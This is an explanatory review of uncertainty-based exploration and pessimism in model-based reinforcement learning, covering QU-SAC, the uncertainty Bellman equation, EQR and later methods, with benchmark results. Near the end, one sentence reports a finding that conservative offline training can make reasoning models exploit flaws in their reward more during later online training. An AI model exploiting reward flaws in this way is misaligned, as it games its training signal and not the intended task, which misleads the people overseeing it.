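A robot's position and speed vary continuously, so the agent cannot keep a table of states. Luis and colleagues start from MBPO (model-based policy optimization; Janner et al., 2019). MBPO uses the real transitions to train several neural networks, each of which predicts a bell curve over the next state and reward. It then simulates short stretches of experience from states the agent has visited, choosing a network at random for each step. It uses this experience to train soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm in which a critic estimates Q-values and an actor chooses actions. SAC also rewards the actor for keeping its choices somewhat random.

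Luis and colleagues treat five such networks as five samples from the posterior. They simulate extra experience with each network on its own and train a separate critic on it. These five critics replace the five solved Bellman equations, and their average gives the mean Q-value. Another network, the U-net, learns the solution of the UBE. It takes a state and an action and returns a variance $U(s,a)$, which training moves towards

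$$\gamma^2u(s,a)+\gamma^2U(s',a'),$$

where $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. The last layer of the U-net can only produce positive numbers. With sparse rewards, Luis and colleagues also had to add a penalty to stop the network from collapsing. The actor then maximises the mean Q-value plus $\lambda\sqrt{U}$, along with SAC's usual reward for randomness.

Luis et al. acknowledge that nobody has proved that a UBE exists in this setting. Their estimate of $u$ is also rough. To estimate the gap to the POMBU bound, they sample ten actions from the policy, but they do not mention sampling next states. If they sampled only actions, the correction accounts for the policy's randomness but not the noise in the environment.

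### Pendulum and walking robots

The first test was a pendulum that starts at rest, hanging down. The agent earns a reward only when the pendulum is close to upright and incurs a penalty for applying force, so an agent that has not found the reward learns to do nothing. Luis and colleagues added random noise to the angle at three levels and ran each method for 75 episodes of 400 steps, with ten seeds.

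Plain SAC soon settled on applying no force. All the model-based methods avoided this, including one that averaged the five critics and added no bonus. The exact UBE was the most reliable across noise levels and beat the POMBU bound at every level. In most cases it learned faster than the other methods and performed at least as well by the end. The ensemble variance gave larger estimates and made learning more erratic. The average without a bonus also performed strongly, which suggests that much of the success came from the ensemble of models and critics rather than from optimism.

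Luis and colleagues also tested three simulated walking robots from the PyBullet suite (HalfCheetah, Walker2D and Ant), again with ten seeds. These robots receive rewards all the time, so they have less need to explore. The exact UBE improved performance, but by less than before, and the average without a bonus was again hard to beat. The ensemble variance severely hurt performance. They say they "cannot make broad claims" from the continuous experiments, but present the results as evidence that a U-net can extend the method beyond grid worlds and that their equation has some advantage over earlier ones.

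Luis and colleagues also varied the number of sampled models in both grid worlds and in the pendulum task without noise. The exact UBE was the best method or close to it at every size, and on DeepSea two models were enough for good results. The ensemble variance method improved with more models, which is consistent with sampling error being part of its weakness. On the pendulum, larger ensembles sometimes did worse. They suspect that when rewards are rare, most critics predict values near zero, so the estimated uncertainty vanishes before the agent has found the reward.

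### Optimism and posterior sampling since 2023

Luis and colleagues take the DeepSea results as a strong argument for exploring with the variance of values. They do not prove a limit on the regret of their algorithm, however, and more recent theory favours PSRL. Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, proved that over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, with $S$ states and $A$ actions, the regret of unmodified PSRL grows as

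$$\sqrt{SAH^3K},$$

up to logarithmic factors and a term that matters only early on. No algorithm can guarantee a better rate for every prior. Their proof allows any prior, including one in which the same wall at two time steps shares one unknown probability. That is the kind of correlation that makes the exact UBE fail.

This guarantee is for Bayesian regret, which is an average over the environments that the prior allows. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that PSRL may still learn slowly in particular environments, and that several newer algorithms combine it with optimism to rule this out. According to *Q-learning with Posterior Sampling* (2025), a single draw from the posterior does not have a high probability of being optimistic. Many algorithms therefore take the highest of several draws.

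PSRL can also be far from optimal on a given task. *Towards instance-dependent regret optimality in Episodic MDPs with Posterior Sampling* (2026) compares it with a variant that receives an ideal exploration policy from an oracle. On two small test problems, RiverSwim and FrozenLake, the variant had much lower regret, although both agents spent most of their episodes exploring. Real agents have no such oracle, but the result shows that the way an agent explores can matter more than the time it spends exploring. This is consistent with the 2023 results, since PSRL can have the best possible guarantee across all problems and still be slow on DeepSea.

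### Later methods based on uncertainty

*Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, Spaan and colleagues, 2025) applies the UBE to AlphaZero and MuZero, game-playing programs that plan by searching a tree of possible moves. It uses the 2018 bound of O'Donoghue and colleagues rather than the exact equation. A network learns the bound and supplies the uncertainty at the ends of the tree, and the search carries it back to the current position. When several simulated paths pass through the same position, the search averages their standard deviations. This is deliberately cautious, because the same learned model produces all the paths and so their errors may be correlated.

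On DeepSea, agents that carried uncertainty through the search learned much faster than agents that used the UBE without doing so. A MuZero agent of the second kind solved a grid of size 40 with only two of five seeds and never solved one of size 50. Janz and colleagues argued in 2019 that the UBE is insufficient for exploration with PSRL, but Oren and colleagues reply that this criticism does not apply to optimistic agents.

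Other recent methods don't use a variance of values. *SOMBRL* (2025) plans with the average model and adds the model's uncertainty to the reward at each step. This is simpler than learning a second recursion, but the uncertainties then add up along the path, as the bonuses do in the chain example. Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, object to adding a bonus to a reward estimate that may itself be wrong. Their agent uses a weighted average of the two, so when it is very uncertain, it largely ignores the estimated reward and explores. The objection seems to apply to the 2023 objective too, which gives the mean Q-value full weight even when the agent has hardly any data.

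Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, identified three reasons why neural estimates of value uncertainty remain unreliable. The estimated uncertainty can vanish in regions without data, learning from successive predictions can destabilise it, and networks can lose their ability to adapt as the places worth exploring change. The paper's algorithm, DEVOTE, addresses all three problems. With five seeds per task, it explored more than its competitors in a maze and with a simulated cheetah, and matched the best of them on DeepSea. It also earned the highest reward in two harder control tasks. A version of posterior sampling with several critics did well in the maze but helped little on DeepSea or with the cheetah.

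DEVOTE can propagate errors with their signs, which preserves the full distribution of values, or propagate only their sizes. Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that using only the sizes gave a more stable signal and better exploration, even though positive and negative errors can then no longer cancel. With neural networks, a more faithful estimate of uncertainty may therefore guide exploration less well, which would weaken the case for an exact variance. They did not test the exact UBE, so we don't know how it would compare with DEVOTE.

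## Risk-aware policy optimization with QU-SAC

If $\lambda$ in the optimistic objective is negative, the agent subtracts the standard deviation instead of adding it, and so avoids actions whose values are uncertain. In the extended paper, Luis and colleagues use both signs in one algorithm, Q-Uncertainty Soft Actor-Critic (QU-SAC). They set $\lambda=1$ for exploration and $\lambda=-1$ for offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed dataset without interacting with the environment. Apart from the settings, the only other change offline is that half of the training data comes from the dataset and half from the learned models.

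### Why the sign changes offline

As an invented example, suppose the mining robot has a dataset with thousands of digs at one wall and a handful at another. It values digging at the first wall at 5, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and at the second at 6, with a standard deviation of 4. With $\lambda=1$, the first wall scores 5.5 and the second 10. With $\lambda=-1$, they score 4.5 and 2. An online robot loses little by trying the second wall because it can check the estimate with a few digs, but an offline robot has to settle on a policy before it can do so.

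Offline training also tends to preserve overestimates. The actor is trained to choose actions to which the critics assign high values, but when an action is missing from the data, a high value is often an error. The critics then use these values in their targets for earlier states, which spreads the error. An online agent would try the action, receive less reward than predicted and correct its estimate. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the theory, recommends pessimism offline for this reason, although pessimism also makes the agent pass over good actions that are missing from the dataset.

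"Risk" here means that the policy's expected return may differ from the agent's estimate of it, not bad luck in a known environment. Granados, Ebrahimi and Pacheco (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Variational Actor-Critic*, study the latter and illustrate it with three actions. The first always gives a reward of 1, the second gives 0 or 4 with equal probability, and the third gives 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. A risk-averse agent takes the first, a risk-neutral agent takes the second, whose mean of 2 is the highest, and a risk-seeking agent takes the third. Their objective is roughly the mean plus a multiple of the variance of the return, so it resembles QU-SAC's. But an agent that knows these odds has no epistemic uncertainty, so QU-SAC's objective would favour the second action for every $\lambda$.

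The penalty doesn't enforce safety constraints either. If a policy earned a high reward by damaging the robot, and there was no uncertainty about that reward given the data, QU-SAC would still choose it.

### A larger and looser signal

QU-SAC keeps the models, critics and U-net of the 2023 neural algorithm but changes the local uncertainty that the U-net propagates. The theory suggests the following estimate, in which model $i$ predicts the next state $s_i'$, the policy picks an action $a_i'$ there, and $\bar Q$ is the average of the critics:

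$$\hat w(s,a)=\mathrm{Var}_i\big[\bar Q(s_i',a_i')\big].$$

This is the local term of the POMBU bound. It already leaves out the correction for aleatoric noise that makes the 2023 equation exact.

Luis and colleagues found that $\hat w$ was typically only about 0.001, which made it hard for the U-net to learn. It also took a lot of computation, because every estimate needs predictions from all the models. The estimate is small wherever the models predict similar next states or the average critic is nearly flat, even if the individual critics disagree widely.

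That combination suggests a problem, because under the theory's assumptions the variance of the Q-values cannot exceed the solution of the recursion with $w$. With a discount factor of 0.99, a local uncertainty of 0.001 at every step adds up to about 0.05. If the variance across the critics is much larger than that, the excess must have another source. Each model may make similar errors at successive steps, as when two attempts share one unknown probability. The critics may also differ because of their random starting weights and training data.

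Luis and colleagues replaced $\hat w$ with a proxy, the variance across the critics at the current state and action:

$$\hat w_{\mathrm{ub}}(s,a)=\mathrm{Var}_i\big[Q_i(s,a)\big].$$

The proxy needs no predictions from the models and gives the U-net a larger signal. But it is already an estimate of the variance of the value, which the recursion is supposed to produce, so feeding it into the recursion counts the same uncertainty again at every step. Luis et al. also compress the U-net's targets with a logarithm to make them easier to learn.

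The four-state example shows the effect. (This calculation is not in the paper.) The true variances are 15.69 at $s_0$ and 25 at $s_2$, and the agent reaches $s_2$ with mean probability 0.65. With exact values for the proxy, the recursion gives

$$15.69+0.65\times25=31.9$$

at $s_0$. That is twice the true variance and well above the POMBU bound of 21.3. The practical algorithm therefore propagates a looser bound than the one the theory improved on.

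The excess grows with task length. If an agent must take $H$ known steps to reach a reward of unknown size with variance $\sigma^2$, the true variance at the start is $\sigma^2$ without discounting, but the proxy gives $H\sigma^2$. If every state had the same variance and the discount factor were 0.99, the U-net would return about 49 times that variance, or seven times the standard deviation. Replacing the ensemble variance with the proxy can therefore have about the same effect as increasing $\lambda$ several-fold.

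With discounting, the proxy's solution can be slightly below the true variance even in the limit of infinitely many samples, where Luis and colleagues call it an upper bound. The U-net also multiplies the proxy by $\gamma^2$, so at the last uncertain step the result is $\gamma^2$ times the true variance, or 98% of it for $\gamma=0.99$.

### Exploration when movement is costly

Luis and colleagues tested the optimistic version on six simulated control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, including swinging up a pendulum and catching a ball in a cup. Rewards were sparse, and a penalty proportional to the square of the action discouraged the agent from moving. Each method ran for 500 episodes of 1,000 steps, with five random seeds.

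QU-SAC with the proxy did best in four of the six tasks and best overall. On the pendulum, MBPO and a version of QU-SAC without a bonus did not explore enough to find the reward. A bonus based directly on the ensemble variance helped, but not with every seed. Luis and colleagues attribute the proxy's advantage to the stronger signal from the U-net, which keeps the agent exploring even when its critics give similar values.

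This is good evidence that a large bonus helps when rewards are sparse and movement is costly. But as in the grid worlds, all the methods with a bonus used $\lambda=1$, so the test does not separate the effect of the bonus's accuracy from the effect of its size. The comparison also left out the exact UBE and the POMBU bound.

### Learning from fixed datasets

Luis and colleagues tested the pessimistic version of QU-SAC on 12 datasets from D4RL, a standard offline benchmark. The datasets cover three simulated robots (Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2D) and four kinds of data, from random behaviour to a mixture that includes expert behaviour. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert. QU-SAC averaged 70.2, compared with published averages for other model-based methods of 66.8 for COMBO, 68.7 for RAMBO and 79.3 for CBOP, which was then the state of the art. RAMBO scored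 slightly higher than QU-SAC (78.0 against 77.1) on the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the scores.

The 70.2 result was obtained with a second source of pessimism, clipped Q-learning, which trains two critics for each model and uses the lower of their two estimates. Luis and colleagues ran each method with and without clipped Q-learning to test whether the uncertainty penalty would be enough on its own. They also reimplemented MOPO, an earlier method that subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the reward at each step.

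| Average score on 12 datasets | One critic per model | Two critics per model, clipped |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty penalty | 48.8 | 70.7 |
| MOPO | 52.1 | 66.8 |
| Ensemble variance | 55.8 | 72.7 |
| Proxy and U-net | 70.4 | 70.2 |

With one critic per model, the proxy was far ahead, and Luis and colleagues conclude that good uncertainty estimates might be sufficient for offline learning. However, four of the twelve datasets, all for the Hopper robot, account for about 85% of the proxy's lead over the ensemble variance. On the other eight, its average lead is about three points.

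With clipping, the advantage disappears, and the version with no uncertainty penalty scores as well as QU-SAC. Luis and colleagues attribute this to the fixed $\lambda$ of −1. They argue that clipping already makes the agent cautious, so the proxy, with its larger estimates, would probably do better with a smaller penalty. That is plausible, but by the same reasoning, the ensemble variance's penalty may have been too small without clipping (the first column). This comparison also omits the exact UBE.

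### Pessimism since QU-SAC

These results are from 2023 and 2024. Penalties are still common in model-based offline learning, according to the overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The usual form subtracts $\lambda u(s,a)$ from each reward, where $u$ is the model's single-step uncertainty. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) warns that poor uncertainty estimates often make such methods perform and generalise badly. It proposes building uncertainty about the transitions into the objective, so that the learned values account for its long-term effect. QU-SAC has a similar aim but estimates the long-term uncertainty separately and subtracts it.

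Choosing $\lambda$ also remains difficult. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers agents that train offline and then continue learning online. A fixed penalty needs careful tuning and can limit exploration online. The paper's algorithm, HiP3, instead treats optimism and pessimism as two objectives and produces a set of policies that balance them differently.

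In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) question whether offline learning needs to penalise uncertainty. Their algorithm, NEUBAY, maximises the average return over an ensemble of 100 models without such a penalty. Its policy has a memory, so it can adapt during deployment as it gathers evidence about which models fit the real environment.

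They illustrate the idea with two slot machines. The dataset contains only plays on the first, which pays out half the time. With a large enough penalty, the agent never tries the second machine. An agent without a penalty tries it briefly at the start of a 100-play episode and then stays with whichever machine is better. This agent loses a little if the second machine is worse, but gains much more if that machine is better. QU-SAC's policy has no memory of earlier plays, so it cannot adapt in this way during deployment.

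Removing the penalty brings back overestimated values, which Ni and colleagues counter by simulating much further ahead. The critic's estimate at the end of a simulated path counts for less the longer the path is. With a discount factor of 0.99, the estimate keeps 86% of its weight after 15 steps, the length QU-SAC uses offline, but only 8% after 256. NEUBAY often simulates between 64 and 512 steps. It still uses the models' disagreement, but only to stop a simulation when the uncertainty exceeds the highest level in the dataset.

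On the 12 datasets that Luis and colleagues used, NEUBAY averaged 80.1, slightly above CBOP's 79.3 but below the 83.6 of VIPO, the best of the pessimistic methods in the comparison. QU-SAC averaged 70.2, well below all three, but the scores are not directly comparable because Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset by testing policies in the real environment, while QU-SAC used the same settings throughout.

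They also added penalties of increasing size to NEUBAY. The two smallest barely changed the average (79.8 and 80.4), but the larger ones reduced it to 73.1 and then 57.4. Penalties still helped on some tasks, such as Hopper's medium dataset, where one raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. So QU-SAC's low score without a penalty or clipping doesn't prove that offline learning requires pessimism. Short simulations and a small ensemble may have contributed to that score, since NEUBAY itself fell to 65.9 with five models.

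NEUBAY is weaker when the data cover only a narrow range of behaviour. On AntMaze, where a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze, it scored 28.8, while the best model-based competitor scored 64.9. Penalties lowered its score further, so a lack of pessimism does not explain the failure. Ni and colleagues suggest restoring the penalty where safety matters more than average performance. However, *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that conservative offline training can make reasoning models exploit flaws in their reward more when they later train online.

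### From the variance to the whole distribution

Even an exact variance doesn't fully describe the distribution of values. At the rock wall of the first section, digging is worth 2 or 8 with equal probability. Suppose another wall hides a chamber worth 20, and the chance of breaking through is 0.2 with probability 0.9 and 0.7 with probability 0.1. Digging there is worth 4 or 14. Both walls have mean 5 and variance 9, so QU-SAC's objective ranks them equally for every $\lambda$, even though the second wall is better in both the worst case and the best case.

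In *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023) learn the whole distribution of the value instead. In his thesis, Luis Goncalves presents this as the natural next step after QU-SAC. The method, Epistemic Quantile-Regression (EQR), describes the distribution by its quantiles, the values below which given shares of the probability lie. EQR repeatedly samples a model from the posterior and calculates the immediate reward plus the discounted average of each quantile over the next states. It then adjusts each quantile of the current state until the right share of these results lies below it. The policy can maximise any smooth function of the quantiles, such as a low quantile for caution or a high one for optimism.

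The theory relies on the same independence assumptions as the exact UBE. In a grid world that violates the assumption that states are never revisited, EQR still predicted the distribution well, but its errors were typically largest at the extreme quantiles, which a very cautious or very optimistic agent would rely on.

EQR also stores each state's quantiles separately, so it doesn't record how the values of different states vary together. When it averages over next states, it matches their quantiles from lowest to highest, as if the values rose and fell together. Suppose two next states are equally likely and their values are independent, each with variance 1. Without discounting, the true variance is 0.5, but this update gives 1, the same as the POMBU bound. (This calculation is not in the paper either.) Learning more of the distribution therefore doesn't guarantee a more accurate variance.

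Luis and colleagues compared a neural version, EQR-SAC, with other methods on 16 DeepMind Control tasks, using ten seeds. After 250 episodes, they report interquartile means of 0.76 for EQR-SAC with an optimistic objective, 0.59 for SAC and 0.51 for QU-SAC, out of a maximum of 1. These results do not clearly show that distributions work better than variances, because the QU-SAC in this comparison has no uncertainty bonus and only maximises the mean of its critics. The optimistic objective of EQR-SAC is also just the mean of the quantiles plus their standard deviation, so it uses the distribution only to calculate the two quantities that QU-SAC normally uses.

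EQR-SAC still scored 0.73 when it maximised only the mean, so optimism explains little of its lead. Further tests showed that much of the gain came from training its critic with targets that average over many simulated next states and actions. QR-MBPO, another distributional method, nearly matched EQR-SAC when trained with the same loss.

The value of optimism also varied by task. The most optimistic of three objectives did best at spinning an object with a simulated finger but worst at reaching for a small target, though both tasks have sparse rewards. When Luis and colleagues added action costs to the cartpole and pendulum tasks, more optimism mostly slowed learning, although QU-SAC had needed a strong bonus on a similar pendulum task. The action costs were higher in the QU-SAC experiments, which may explain the difference.

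Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, keep the variance but avoid training an ensemble. They start with a network $g$ whose weights are random and never change, and use it to invent a reward for each transition:

$$r_g=g(s,a)-\gamma\,g(s',a').$$

Under this reward, the correct Q-value is $g$. Zanger and colleagues train a second network to learn these Q-values from the dataset. The network can recover $g$ where the data cover everything the policy will do, but if the policy later departs from the data, an error remains at the earlier states too. The square of this error measures the uncertainty. Ordinary value learning therefore captures long-term uncertainty without a separate recursion for the variance. They prove that for infinitely wide networks, half the expected squared error equals the variance across an ensemble of independently initialised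 Q-functions.

They tested the method in a grid world where an agent has to open a door of a given colour. The dataset came from a policy that was expert at some tasks but consistently failed at others, and the agent could reject some tasks before starting them. On the largest grids, the new method's average return was 6.72, compared with 6.53 for an ensemble of 35 networks and 3.39 for an agent that rejected tasks at random. This is strong evidence that one model can replace a large ensemble for this purpose, though the test did not include continuous control.

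It measures how much Q-functions vary with their random starting weights, whereas the exact UBE measures how much values vary across the environments in a posterior. For a given policy, the formula for infinitely wide networks depends on which states and actions the data contain but not on the rewards. The POMBU bound and the exact UBE do depend on the rewards, through the values of the next states.
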